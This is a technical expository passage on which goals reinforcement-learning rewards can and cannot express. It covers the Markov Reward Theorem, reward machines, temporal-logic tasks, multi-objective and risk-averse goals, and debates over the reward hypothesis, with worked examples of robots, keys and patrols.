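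Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022), in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making*, obtained the same form by adding only one axiom, memorylessness, to the classical four. Memorylessness requires that an agent comparing two futures from its current state can ignore how it got there. Each step then needs two numbers, a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. A stronger axiom, additivity, makes all the multipliers equal to 1, so the utility is the plain sum of rewards. A still stronger axiom covers goals for which only the start and the end matter, as in chess or freestyle swimming but not in figure skating. The utility of an attempt is then a number attached to its final state minus a number attached to its first.

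Bowling and colleagues extended these results to environments where the latest observation does not reveal everything relevant. Their fifth condition covers the two main earlier axioms, additivity and memorylessness. It is equivalent to additivity if γ(t) = 1 on every step. If γ(t) may also be greater than 1, it is equivalent to memorylessness, except for steps with a factor of 0, after which all futures are equally good.

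All three theorems require the rewards to rank every pair of policies or gambles correctly, including bad ones. The task is much easier if the designer cares only about the best policy. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh note that if the designer already knows the best action in each state, it is enough to give that action a reward of 1 and any other action −1. Pitis proves that for any fixed γ below 1 there is a reward that gives the optimal policy its true utility, but computing it requires the utilities of optimal behaviour. In both cases, the designer must solve the problem before specifying the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, give another reason for ranking all the policies. An agent in a complex environment rarely finds the best policy, so the reward has to distinguish between the imperfect policies that training produces.

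### Reaching an exit

Suppose the goal is to reach an exit, with no time limit. A history has a utility of 1 if it includes a step through the exit and 0 otherwise. Call the step through the exit e and any other step w.

The step w has a utility of 0 on its own, so r(w) = 0. The steps w and then e together have a utility of 1, so γ(w) = (1 − 0)/1 = 1. The step e has a utility of 1 on its own, so r(e) = 1. Going through the exit twice is no better than going through it once, so γ(e) = (1 − 1)/1 = 0.

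These numbers work for every history. Each ordinary step adds no reward and leaves the utility of what follows unchanged. The exit step adds 1, and nothing after it counts, so the expected return is the probability of reaching the exit. The exit step needs a factor of 0 because with γ(e) = 1 an agent could walk in and out of the exit and collect a reward each time.

A designer can add dangers in the same way. If falling into a pit makes the attempt fail, the step into the pit gets r = 0 and γ = 0, so an agent that falls in earns nothing afterwards. The goal becomes reaching the exit without first falling into the pit, and it still fits the theorem because each step has the same effect whatever came before it.

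### Taking the key before opening the door

In the next task, the effect of a step depends on the past. A robot in a flat must take the key from its hook and then leave through the front door, which opens from the inside without a key and locks behind the robot. An attempt succeeds if the robot has taken the key before it first opens the door. If the door also needed the key from the inside, a reward of 1 for opening it would be enough, because the robot could not open it without taking the key first.

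Consider three steps: "key", "door" and "wait". A history that consists only of "door" has a utility of 0, since the robot is outside without the key. A history that consists only of "wait" also has a utility of 0. After "key", however, the two differ, because "key, door" is a success and "key, wait" is not. The theorem would require

u(key·door) = r(key) + γ(key) × 0 and u(key·wait) = r(key) + γ(key) × 0.

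The right-hand sides are equal, but the utilities on the left are 1 and 0, so no choice of r and γ can satisfy both equations, even if discount factors above 1 are allowed. The fifth condition would require the designer to be indifferent between a gamble between "key, door" and "wait" and a gamble between "key, wait" and "door", although only the first gamble can succeed.

A reward of 0.5 for taking the key and 0.5 for reaching the door, where the attempt ends, can rank a robot that never succeeds above one that often does. A robot that takes the key once and leaves gets 1, as it should. But a robot that always leaves without the key gets 0.5, while one that completes the task in 40 per cent of attempts and does nothing in the rest averages only 0.4. If a robot can hang the key up and take it again, it can also collect 0.5 any number of times.

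The missing memory affects the policy as well as the reward. Suppose the hook is at the left end of a corridor, the door is at the right end and the robot starts in the middle. A robot that knows only its position can't tell, when it is in the middle, whether it has already fetched the key. If it always turns right there, it leaves without the key, and if it always turns left, it never leaves. It can only do better by choosing at random. A robot that turns left 99 times in 100 succeeds with probability 0.99, but on average it walks to the hook 99 times before it leaves.

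### Adding memory to the state

The solution is to record the robot's progress and make this record part of the state. The record can be a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of internal states that moves from one to another when certain events occur. For this task it needs only the states "no key", "has key" and "ended".

| Progress so far | Event | New progress | Reward | Discount factor |
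|---|---|---|---|---|
| no key | takes the key | has key | 0 | 1 |
| no key | opens the door | ended | 0 | 0 |
| has key | opens the door | ended | 1 | 0 |
| no key or has key | anything else | unchanged | 0 | 1 |

The designer combines the automaton with the environment by pairing each position with each record of progress. The middle of the corridor becomes two states, "middle, no key" and "middle, has key". When the robot moves, its position changes according to the environment and its progress changes according to the table. "Door without the key" and "door with the key" are now different steps, with utilities of 0 and 1, so the contradiction disappears. The value function can also give turning right in the middle a value of 0 without the key and 1 with it.

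The robot has to see its progress or remember it. If only the designer's program records that progress, the reward is Markov for the program but still depends on the past for the robot. Bowling and colleagues allow for this difference by letting the designer observe more than the agent. They suggest that a designer with such a program could meet a version of their fifth condition for goals that otherwise break it.

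Pitis gives a procedure for finding how much memory a goal needs. Two histories that end in the same state of the environment can share a memory state if the designer's preferences about what should happen next are the same after both. In the key task, the designer wants the same things after every history in which the robot has neither taken the key nor opened the door, however long it has wandered. After the door has opened, no future is better than any other, so success and failure can share one state. This gives the three states in the table. For some goals the procedure yields infinitely many classes of histories, so no finite automaton has enough states. A record of the past also doesn't help with goals that can't be turned into single-step rewards for other reasons, such as those of Skalse and Abate that depend on what the agent could have done.

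### Reward machines

*Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) turned such automata into a general way to program rewards. A reward machine has a finite set of states and a starting state. A separate program, the labelling function, detects which events from a fixed list have just occurred in the environment, such as "has coffee" or "at the office". Based on its current state and these events, the machine moves to its next state and outputs a reward. In the general version, it outputs a reward function instead, so the reward can still depend on the details of the step.

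Their standard example is an office laid out as a grid, where a robot can collect coffee and mail, deliver them and break decorations by stepping on them. One machine gives a reward of 1 if the robot delivers coffee without breaking anything. Another, with five states, rewards the robot for delivering both coffee and mail, in either order. A third gives a reward of 1 each time the robot finishes a patrol of four points in sequence. This machine returns to its starting state after every reward, so the task never ends.

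A machine also gives the agent information that a reward alone does not. Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, point out that somebody has to program the reward anyway, so there is little reason to hide the program from the agent. Their 2018 method, Q-learning for reward machines, keeps a separate action-value function for each state of the machine. After each real step, the agent works out what reward and what new machine state would have followed from every machine state it might have been in. If it took action a in position s and ended up in position s′, it updates the estimate for each machine state u towards

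r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, u′, a′),

where r and u′ are the reward and the next machine state that would have followed from u.

Suppose the robot in the flat opens the door without the key on its first attempt. It receives 0 and lowers its estimate for doing that. It also learns from this attempt that opening the door with the key would have earned 1, even though it has never touched the key. This inference is sound because the robot's movements and the door work the same way with or without the key, which would not be true if the door were locked from the inside.

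Toro Icarte and colleagues prove that Q-learning for reward machines converges to an optimal policy when a table can hold all the values and the number and length of attempts grow without limit. Methods that train a separate policy for each subtask do not always have this guarantee. For example, a robot that must bring coffee to an office might have a choice of two coffee machines, one 3 steps from the robot and 20 from the office, the other 5 steps from the robot and 4 from the office. A policy trained only to get coffee quickly goes to the nearer machine and needs 23 steps in all, although the other route takes 9. Q-learning for reward machines avoids this mistake because its estimate for fetching coffee from a machine includes the value of being at that machine with the coffee.

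Toro Icarte and colleagues describe work on translating other task languages into reward machines automatically and on learning the machines from data or demonstrations, so designers do not have to draw them by hand.

The main limit of a reward machine is its finite memory. It can distinguish histories only by patterns that regular expressions can describe, which include sequences, loops and conditions, but not counting without an upper bound. A machine with eleven states can count to ten, but no finite machine can check that a robot has put back exactly as many boxes as it took out if the number of boxes is unlimited. *Counting reward automata* are one proposed extension. *Pushdown Reward Machines for Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the idea to pushdown machines, which have a stack, a memory that can grow without limit but gives access only from the top. A stack could record each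 box when the robot takes it out and remove the record when the robot puts it back.

Even a finite memory can be too large in practice. If a robot has to run n errands in any order, the machine must record which ones it has done, and there are 2ⁿ possibilities. For 20 errands this is about a million, and combining the machine with the environment multiplies the number of positions by the same factor. Every success-or-failure task with a fixed maximum length and finitely many possible steps has some finite machine, since the machine could store the whole history, so for these tasks it is more useful to ask whether a small one exists.

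### Tasks that never end

A guard robot might have to keep visiting rooms A and B for ever and never enter room C. No finite history can show that it has succeeded, because it could always stop visiting room A tomorrow. Linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, can express the task exactly. It writes G for "at every moment from now on" and F for "now or at some later moment". The task is

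G F a ∧ G F b ∧ G ¬c,

where a, b and c mean that the robot is in the corresponding room, ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". "G F a" requires that at every moment a visit to room A is still to come, so the robot must visit it infinitely often. Abel and colleagues mention proposals by Littman and others to specify tasks for learning agents in variants of this logic.

A small automaton can track the task. Its state records which of the two rooms the robot must visit next. It registers a completed round when the robot has visited A and then B, and moves to a permanent failure state if the robot enters C. Choosing the rewards is the hard part. An obvious choice is to give a reward of 1 for each completed round and discount at a constant rate.

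Suppose the robot has two methods. The careful one takes ten steps per round and never fails. The fast one takes two steps per round, but has a 1 per cent chance of slipping into room C before completing each round. The careful method fulfils the task with probability 1 and the fast one with probability 0, because a robot that takes the same risk for ever will eventually slip. The discounted returns, to the nearest whole number, are as follows.

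| Discount factor | Careful method | Fast method | Higher return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 10 | 33 | fast |
| 0.999 | 100 | 83 | careful |
| 0.9999 | 1,000 | 97 | careful |

A discount factor close to 1 solves the problem for this particular risk, but not for all smaller risks. The fast method has the higher return whenever its chance of getting through a round safely is greater than γ⁸. With γ = 0.999, this means a risk per round below about 0.8 per cent, and with γ = 0.9999, below about 0.08 per cent. So for every discount factor below 1, there is a building in which the agent prefers the fast method, even though it is certain to fail eventually. A penalty for entering room C changes the threshold, but with any finite penalty, taking a small enough risk still gives the higher return.

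Averaging the reward per step avoids discounting but does not separate reliability from speed. The careful method averages 0.1 per step. A third method has a 50 per cent chance of failing at the outset and otherwise completes a round every two steps for ever, so it averages 0.25. It ranks higher even though it fulfils the task only half the time.

Discount factors that vary from step to step come closer. Let each completed round earn a small reward ε and carry the factor 1 − ε. Entering room C earns 0 with a factor of 0, and every other step earns 0 with a factor of 1. After k rounds the return is

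1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ,

which approaches 1 if the rounds go on for ever, however long each one takes. The careful method now has a value of exactly 1. The fast method has a value of about 0.50 if ε = 0.01 and about 0.09 if ε = 0.001, and its value falls towards the correct 0 as ε shrinks. These rewards have the form that the Markov Reward Theorem allows. Hahn and colleagues built a learning method on an equivalent idea in *Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2019), where each such event has a small chance of ending the attempt as a success.

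But ε has to be small compared with the risks in the environment. Suppose the fast method has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing each round, while the alternative has a 10 per cent chance of failing at the start and is safe after that. With ε = 0.01, the fast method has a value of 0.99 and the alternative 0.9, although their true probabilities of success are 0 and 0.9. A designer cannot tell whether ε is small enough without knowing the smallest relevant risk.

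### How much experience is enough

The same problem limits what an agent can learn, whatever reward it uses. Suppose the guard robot can patrol by a left-hand loop or a right-hand loop. One loop is perfectly safe, but the other has a patch of floor where the robot slips into room C on average once in 100 million rounds. The robot does not know which loop has the patch, and it can practise for a million rounds before choosing.

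The chance that it slips even once during practice is at most 1 per cent. If it never slips, its experience is the same whether the patch is on the left or the right, so it has no evidence about which loop is dangerous. Whatever rule it uses to choose, it will then pick the dangerous loop at least half the time in at least one of the two buildings. Its overall chance of picking the dangerous loop in that building is therefore at least 49.5 per cent, and that choice reduces its probability of fulfilling the task from 1 to 0.

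More practice does not remove the problem, because the same argument works for a billion rounds if the patch is a thousand times rarer. So no number of rounds fixed in advance can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every building with this layout. Alur and colleagues proved a result of this kind for safety requirements in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). Yang, Littman and Carbin proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021) that such a guarantee is possible only for formulas that always turn out true or false within a fixed number of steps.

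This result does not apply to discounted rewards, because they give little weight to the distant future. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, everything after the first thousand steps adds less than 0.005 to the return. A slip that happens once in 100 million rounds then hardly affects the value of either loop, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the return. This discounting makes the task learnable, but it also made the robot prefer the fast method.

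A time limit has a similar effect and is easier to interpret. If the robot must patrol for only 100 rounds, the dangerous loop succeeds with probability of about 0.999999, and both choices are nearly optimal. In Littman and colleagues' 2017 variant of temporal logic, each requirement instead expires after a random time.

The goal of reaching an exit fits the Markov Reward Theorem, but it has the same weakness if there is no time limit. Suppose one jammed door never opens and another opens on average once in 100 million tries. An agent that keeps trying the second door will eventually get out, so the value of doing so is 1, while the value of trying only the first door is 0. A million tries at each door will probably not show which one can open.

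A guarantee is possible if the designer knows a lower limit on the relevant probabilities. If every dangerous loop causes a slip at least once in 10,000 rounds on average, about 46,000 rounds on such a loop will reveal the danger with 99 per cent probability.

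## Which goals can no summed reward express?

The key task could be expressed with single-step rewards once the state recorded whether the robot had the key. Many goals that seem impossible to express with rewards need only a similar addition to the state. Others can't be expressed however much the state records. Some of these depend on an average over many attempts, but a reward can only be based on one attempt at a time.

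### Three definitions of a task

Whether a reward expresses a task depends on what counts as the task. One could say that the task is simply to find the best policy, but Abel and colleagues consider this too narrow. In a grid with a goal and a fire, it makes no distinction between a robot that walks into the fire and one that never leaves the start, because neither follows the best policy. They therefore work with three broader definitions:

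- a set of acceptable policies, which must all have the same value, higher than that of any other policy;
- an ordering of policies, possibly with some pairs left unranked, which the values must reproduce;
- an ordering of trajectories (sequences of states and actions of a fixed length), which the returns must reproduce. An example is the task of safely reaching a goal in under thirty steps, or else just a subgoal in under twenty.

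The environment has finitely many states and actions and a fixed discount factor. Policies are deterministic, meaning they always take the same action in a given state, and only their values at the starting state count. For each definition, Abel and colleagues prove that some environment has a task that no Markov reward can express.

In one of their examples, a robot on a grid must always move in the same direction, whichever direction it chooses. The state is the robot's position. If a reward made "always left" and "always up" optimal from every square, left and up would both be best actions in every square. A robot that went left in some squares and up in others would then earn just as much reward while failing the task.

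The other example needs only two states. Imagine a robot that walks back and forth between two rooms and shows a red or a blue light in each. The task is to show different colours in the two rooms, so "red, blue" and "blue, red" are acceptable, while "red, red" and "blue, blue" are not. Under any Markov reward,

V(red, blue) + V(blue, red) = V(red, red) + V(blue, blue),

because each side contains the reward for each colour in each room once, with the same discounting. If both acceptable policies had a higher value than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. Abel and colleagues find that no other discount factor helps, and neither does changing how the actions move the robot.

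Bowling and colleagues trace this failure to their fifth condition, since the right colour in one room depends on what the robot did in the other. They also report that adding the last colour shown to the state resolves it, because the designer can then give a reward of 1 for each change of colour. Similarly, a robot that remembers its last move can earn a reward for repeating it.

Both problems also disappear if the designer only needs to make one deterministic policy optimal, since the designer can then penalise every action that the policy does not prescribe. Skalse and Abate show that this works for a set of policies too, if the designer can list the permitted actions in each state. In the two-room example, the list would have to permit both colours in each room, so it would also permit "red, red". A Markov reward cannot make randomness necessary either. If playing rock, paper and scissors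 with equal probability is optimal, then always playing rock is too.

### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

Abel and colleagues give an algorithm that finds a suitable reward or proves that there is none. It uses the fact that the value of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards,

V = Σ ρ(s, a) R(s, a),

where ρ(s, a) is the expected number of times that the policy takes action a in state s, with later times discounted. These visit counts do not depend on the rewards, so the algorithm can compute them first. The requirements on the values then become linear equations and inequalities in the unknown rewards, which a standard method, linear programming, can solve.

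The program takes a set of acceptable policies and requires them all to have the same value. Unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state form the "fringe". The program requires each of these to be worse than the acceptable policies by at least a margin ε, and chooses rewards that make ε as large as possible. Checking the fringe is enough because improvements in one state at a time lead from any policy to an optimal one. Such a path from an unacceptable policy must pass through the fringe, so some fringe policy is at least as good as the one where the path started. A suitable reward exists only if the largest possible ε is above 0, in which case the program has found one.

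With γ = 0.5, the robot with the lights makes 4/3 discounted visits to the first room and 2/3 to the second. Let a and b be the rewards in the first and second room, and let V be the common value of the two acceptable policies. The program requires

4/3 a(red) + 2/3 b(red) + ε ≤ V and 4/3 a(blue) + 2/3 b(blue) + ε ≤ V.

Adding these gives 2V + 2ε ≤ 2V, because the reward terms on the left add up to the values of the two acceptable policies. So ε cannot be positive, and the program reports that no reward exists.

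Suppose instead that every policy except "blue, blue" is acceptable. If the three acceptable policies must have the same value, the equation for the two rooms gives "blue, blue" that value as well. But a reward of 1 for red and 0 for blue works if the acceptable policies can differ in value, as long as each beats "blue, blue". Abel and colleagues call this looser criterion the range version.

The algorithm runs in polynomial time, meaning its running time is at most some fixed power of the size of the problem. That size includes the list of policies, and even an environment with 20 states and three actions has about 3.5 billion deterministic policies.

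Abel and colleagues tested whether inexpressible tasks are rare by generating small random environments, usually with four states and three actions, and drawing 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some sets had no suitable reward. The share of expressible sets was higher under the range version, and it fell as the sets grew larger and the policies in them became less alike. The researchers warn that these trends may depend on their choice of environments. Random sets of policies are not typical of what people want, so although the experiment shows that inexpressible tasks are common among all possible tasks, it doesn't show that designers often meet them.

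They also tested a reward that the algorithm had produced for a grid with a fire, where 35 per cent of moves slip sideways. The two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the robot moved in a direction that could not take it into the fire and relied on a slip to carry it onwards. With this reward, Q-learning soon found one of the two policies. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because that reward makes other policies optimal.

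The linear program can assign any numerical rewards. Abel and colleagues prove that a version of the problem that permits only finitely many values is NP-hard, so nobody knows a polynomial-time method for it and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Their proof uses rewards of 0 and 1, so it applies to success and failure. In the proof, an agent makes one choice, and each action leads by chance to one of several end states. The designer has a list of comparisons between actions and must decide which end states count as successes so that all the comparisons hold.

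This problem can encode a well-known kind of logic puzzle. Each yes-or-no variable gets two end states, one for "true" and one for "false", and an action that leads to each with probability one half. This action must be better than certain failure and worse than certain success, so exactly one of the two end states has to be a success. The condition "at least one of these three statements is true" is represented by an action that leads to the three corresponding end states with equal probability and must be better than certain failure. An efficient way of choosing the successes would therefore solve every puzzle of this kind efficiently. Random labels avoid the difficulty here because they allow the expected reward of an end state to be any number between 0 and 1, so linear programming works again.

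### Several objectives

Bowling and colleagues describe an autonomous taxi that should balance safety, punctuality and energy use. Suppose that the designer has a separate reward for each objective and a rule that ranks policies by their expected returns on all of them. Skalse and Abate prove that if a single Markov reward reproduces this ranking, then a weighted sum

R = w₁R₁ + w₂R₂ + … + wₖRₖ

with fixed weights reproduces it too. The single reward has to rank all policies correctly, including random ones, in the same environment and with the same discount factor. A rule that does not amount to fixed weights therefore has no equivalent Markov reward. Skalse and Abate compare this to a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955. It concerns a group whose preferences, like those of its members, follow expected utility. If the group is indifferent between two gambles whenever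 all its members are, its utility must be a weighted sum of theirs.

The theorem excludes, for example, the goal of maximising whichever objective is doing worst. Suppose a drone can take one box of medicine a day to village A or village B, and the designer wants the worse-served village to receive as much as possible on average. Always flying to the same village scores 0, because the other gets nothing. Tossing a coin each morning gives each village an average of half a box a day, so it scores 0.5. But under a summed reward, the value of tossing a coin is the average of the values of always flying to A and always flying to B, so it cannot be higher than both.

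If an attempt lasts a month and the state records all deliveries so far, the designer can reward the drone at the end for the number of boxes the worse-served village received. This encourages fairness within each month. The original goal required fairness only on average, so a drone could meet it by choosing one village at random each month and serving only that village. The designer may well have wanted fairness within each month, which a reward can express.

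A summed reward also cannot express a rule that puts safety first and uses speed only to break ties. With a weight of 1,000 for safety and 1 for speed, a policy that gives up 0.0001 of expected safety for 0.5 of expected speed gains 0.4 overall, although the rule forbids this exchange. Increasing the weight on safety makes the forbidden exchanges smaller but does not remove them. This impossibility holds whenever at least two of the objectives matter and rank policies in ways that are neither identical nor exactly opposite. In practice a large weight may be good enough, but Skalse and Abate leave open how much a designer would lose by using one.

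A third rule that no summed reward can express is to maximise one reward while keeping the average of another above a limit. Bowling and colleagues illustrate it with an agent that chooses L or R twice, which gives four possible histories.

| History | First reward | Second reward |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 1 | −1 |
| LR | 0 | −1 |
| RL | 1 | −1 |
| RR | 0 | 1 |

The goal is to maximise the expected first reward, provided that the expected second reward is not negative. Option A is a fair coin toss between RL and RR, and option B is always LL. The designer then mixes each option with RR, so the agent follows the original option half the time and RR the other half.

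| Option | Expected first reward | Expected second reward | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0 | yes |
| B | 1 | −1 | no |
| A mixed with RR | 0.25 | 0.5 | yes |
| B mixed with RR | 0.5 | 0 | yes |

A is better than B because B breaks the limit. After each is mixed with the same third option, both mixtures are within the limit, and the one containing B is better because it earns more of the first reward. This reversal violates the independence condition, which says that such mixing must not change the order of the options. Expected utility depends on that condition, so even a reward that depends on the whole history cannot express the goal.

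Replacing the limit with a penalty does not solve the problem. Suppose the agent maximises the first reward plus w times the second. LL and RL are worth 1 − w each, and RR is worth w. If w is below one half, the agent always chooses LL or RL and breaks the limit. If w is above one half, it always chooses RR and earns none of the first reward. If w is exactly one half, LL, RL and RR are equally good, so the even mix the designer wants is optimal, but so is breaking the limit every time.

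A success-or-failure reward can, however, express a limit on each attempt. For example, if every journey must have a second reward of at least 0, only RR is acceptable. The limit "at most one journey in a hundred may end with a scratch" is different because it applies to the policy as a whole, so nobody can tell from one journey whether the taxi complies.

### Aversion to risk

Most people would prefer $900,000 for certain to a 50 per cent chance of $2 million, although the gamble is worth $1 million on average. Economists often explain this with a concave utility function f, which gives less weight to each additional dollar. A cautious person then maximises the average of f(G), where G is the total reward. Skalse and Abate examine whether a designer can produce the same caution by changing the rewards for individual steps.

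They consider two Markov rewards with the same fixed discount factor of at least 0.5. If the two returns, G₁ and G₂, rank all infinite sequences of states and actions in the same order, then

G₁ = bG₂ + a

for some number a and some positive number b. Such a change of scale has no effect on the agent's attitude to risk. It follows that no Markov reward can turn a return that varies into its logarithm or into any of the other standard risk-averse utilities. Skalse and Abate do not know whether the minimum of 0.5 is necessary, but it excludes few practical cases, since designers typically use 0.9 or more.

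In a small example without discounting, an agent can score 0 or 1 on each of two steps, and its utility is the square root of its total score. Totals of 0, 1 and 2 therefore have utilities of 0, 1 and about 1.41. For summed rewards to match these utilities, the first point must be worth 1 and the second about 0.41. But a Markov reward for scoring on the second step cannot depend on whether the agent scored on the first.

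The theorem covers every conceivable sequence, including those that the environment makes impossible. Skalse and Abate note that if only one path leads to each state, the state determines the whole history and the designer can apply any function f. They object that this would require detailed knowledge of the environment and that the reward would not transfer to a different environment. A more general solution is to add the running total to the state and give a reward of f(G) at the end of the attempt.

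The same addition turns "get a return of at least c" into a success-or-failure goal. Let b be the return that the agent still needs, starting at c. After a reward r, it becomes

b′ = (b − r)/γ,

and the attempt succeeds if b is 0 or less at the end. Suppose that one undiscounted round is left, in which the agent can take one point for certain or a 40 per cent chance of two. It should take the certain point if it needs one and gamble if it needs two. An agent that does not know its total cannot make this distinction. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, mention recent "stock-augmented" methods that handle related goals, such as keeping a return within a given range. The price is a larger state, since the total may take many values.

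One form of risk aversion needs no running total. The following derivation does not come from the papers cited here, but it is easy to check. Suppose that rewards are never negative, that there is no discounting and that a return G has the utility 1 − exp(−αG), where a larger α means more caution. If the next reward is r and the return after it is G′, then

1 − exp(−α(r + G′)) = [1 − exp(−αr)] + exp(−αr)[1 − exp(−αG′)].

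This is the recursion from the Markov Reward Theorem, with

r′ = 1 − exp(−αr) and γ′ = exp(−αr).

Because r is never negative, γ′ is between 0 and 1, as the theorem requires. Since r′ and γ′ add up to 1, the task is equivalent to one with a success-or-failure reward. After each original reward r, the attempt ends in success with probability r′ and otherwise continues. The chance that it never succeeds is exp(−αG), so the probability of success is 1 − exp(−αG), which is the utility.

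For example, suppose an agent must choose between a certain return of 5 and a 50 per cent chance of 11. With α = 0.2, the certain return has a utility of 0.63 and the gamble 0.44, so the agent chooses the certain return. With α = 0.01, the utilities are about 0.049 and 0.052, so it chooses the gamble.

This does not contradict the theorem of Skalse and Abate, which assumes that both returns use the same fixed discount factor. Here the new discount factor depends on the reward, and a large reward makes everything after it count for less. If the original task were discounted at a fixed γ below 1, the last bracket in the equation would contain γα instead of α. The agent's caution would then change with every step, so the agent would have to keep track of time. The exponential form is special because the past total scales all later differences in utility by the same factor, so that total never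 affects which gamble is better.

Some people express caution by subtracting a penalty for variance from the average return. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses a second reward of 0 or 1. If the penalty is large enough (more than twice the variance, for a fair coin), the best policy is to choose the opposite of the first reward, so that the total is always 1. The agent has to remember the first reward to do this, and Bowling and colleagues say that adding it to the state solves the problem.

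That is true of the best policy but not of the whole ranking of policies. If the score is the mean total minus four times its variance, a coin toss between totals of 1 and 2 scores 1.5 − 4 × 0.25 = 0.5, while a certain total of 1 scores 1. A summed reward can't rank the coin toss below both of its outcomes, whatever information the state includes. This limitation is hardly a flaw here, since the coin toss never yields less than the certain total and few people would want an agent to avoid the toss.

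### Requirements about what remains possible

The instruction "You should always be able to return to the start" restricts an agent to states from which it could return, even if it never does. Skalse and Abate call such tasks modal, after the philosophical term for facts about what is possible or necessary. They represent these tasks with a reward that may depend on the environment's transition probabilities as well as on the current state and action. For example, an agent might earn 1 for reaching a goal and −1 for entering any state from which it cannot return to the start.

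They prove that in any one known environment, an ordinary Markov reward can produce the same ranking of policies. But no single ordinary reward does so in every environment, unless the dependence on the transition probabilities does not affect the ranking.

Suppose two buildings differ only in one door, which opens from both sides in the first building and locks behind the robot in the second. Going through the door is harmless in the first building but breaks the rule in the second, so the reward for that step has to differ. Memory does not help, because a robot that goes through the door and never tries to return has the same history in both buildings. To judge the attempt, a verifier needs more than the history, such as a plan of the building.

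A designer could list every state from which return is impossible. Skalse and Abate consider this contrary to the purpose of reinforcement learning, which is to let agents pursue tasks in environments that nobody has mapped. They add that if an agent trains in an imperfect simulation, a modal rule against states from which danger is close may protect it better in the real world than a simpler rule against the dangerous states themselves.

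Abel and colleagues give a simpler example of how a reward can depend on the environment. An agent must press button 1 in state A and button 2 in state B. In the first environment, button 1 leaves the agent in place and button 2 moves it to the other state. In the second environment, the buttons' effects are swapped. The same instructions therefore keep the agent in A in the first environment and in B in the second. A single reward that depends only on the state can express the task in either environment but not in both. An easy solution in this case is to reward the correct button presses.

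For modal tasks, Skalse and Abate outline a method in which the agent learns extra value functions. One estimates how well the agent could return to the start from each state, and the main reward shrinks towards 0 where this estimate is low. For the rule about nearby danger, the agent learns a value function for an extra task that gives a reward of 1 for entering an unsafe state, with a discount factor of 0.7. A state one step from danger has a value of 1, a state two steps away 0.7 and a state three steps away 0.49, and the designer subtracts this value from the main reward. The agent can learn these values without a map, but Skalse and Abate have not implemented the method.

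### Is reward enough?

Skalse and Abate first presented their three classes of tasks as a disproof of Sutton's reward hypothesis. Since the hypothesis covers all goals, a single legitimate goal that no reward can express would refute it. Bowling and colleagues conclude instead that the hypothesis holds for exactly those goals that meet their assumptions and conditions. The two positions share most of the mathematics but differ on whether a goal that breaks one of the conditions is still legitimate.

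Limits on averages are the hardest case for the hypothesis, because people do set them, for instance when a regulator caps an accident rate. But an agent that follows the mixture of B and RR in the example above may toss a coin and find that it must carry out B, a plan that the designer would reject on its own. Defenders of the independence condition can call this incoherent. A regulator could reply that the cap was meant for the whole fleet of taxis, not for a single journey. Bowling and colleagues discuss the psychological evidence that people often violate the conditions of expected utility. They answer that a person's goals are distinct from the behaviour used to pursue them.

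In "Reward is enough" (2021), Silver and colleagues defended the broader hypothesis that intelligence serves the maximisation of reward. This is harder to test with these theorems because, on a natural reading, it requires only that some reward in a rich enough environment would call for all the abilities that make up intelligence. Such a reward might exist even if rewards cannot express many other goals. Abel and colleagues leave open whether rewards can produce the right kinds of cognition as well as the right behaviour.

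Vamplew and colleagues replied to Silver and colleagues in "Scalar reward is not enough" (2022). According to Skalse and Abate, Vamplew's group argues that learning with several separate rewards captures important aspects of intelligence that learning with a single reward does not, and compares the two as foundations for general intelligence, including their feasibility and safety. The group's arguments are qualitative and draw on biological evidence. The theorem about fixed weights supports part of their case by showing that several rewards can express goals that one cannot, but it does not show that an intelligent agent must have such goals.

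Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, apply the conditions of Bowling and colleagues to living things. They accept the reward hypothesis on its own terms but argue that organisms violate two of the conditions, completeness and independence. They argue that completeness fails because evolution produces organisms for different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, and no common scale ranks one above the other. They argue that independence fails because an animal must keep its temperature, acidity and other variables within lethal limits, which they treat as constraints on averages, like the one on the second reward in the example. They concede that having many drives is not a problem in itself, because a fixed formula could combine them into one number.

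Neither argument is conclusive. A grasshopper may have complete preferences about its own future even though nobody can rank grass against grasshoppers. An animal dies when its temperature goes too high on a particular day, whatever its average temperature. A lethal limit of this kind applies to each attempt, and a reward of 1 for surviving long enough to reproduce can express it. The argument from independence works only if the animal has a budget for average risk, as in the paper's example of gathering food while "keeping risk within a survival budget".

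Abel and Ho treat rewards as a language for describing goals. A reward of 7 gets its meaning only from how rewards combine into values and how those values rank policies, so two different rewards mean the same thing if they produce the same ranking. They restate the 2021 theorem as the claim that every finite environment has a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. This is too strong, because in an environment with a single state a designer can reward the acceptable actions.

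Abel and Ho list constraints, risk-sensitive objectives and orders of priority as more expressive than Markov rewards. They also compare how easily an agent can compute with each goal language. Markov rewards are relatively easy to compute with because they allow dynamic programming, in which the agent calculates the value of a state from the values of the states that follow. Abel and Ho list constrained and risk-sensitive goals as supporting dynamic programming too. For goals that ask only for a good enough result, they list the computational advantages as unknown.

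## What can a value function predict, and what lies beyond it?

The recursion behind the Bellman equation holds for any number that adds up over time, not only reward. So an agent can use the same recursion to predict how much energy it will consume, how often it will bump into a wall or how long it will take to get home.

A general value function predicts such a total. It has a signal C, which is the number to add up, and a policy π, the behaviour that the prediction is about. It also has a stopping rule, given by the probability γ(s) that the sum continues once the agent has entered state s. The recursion is

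V(s) = E[Cₜ₊₁ + γ(Sₜ₊₁)V(Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ = s].

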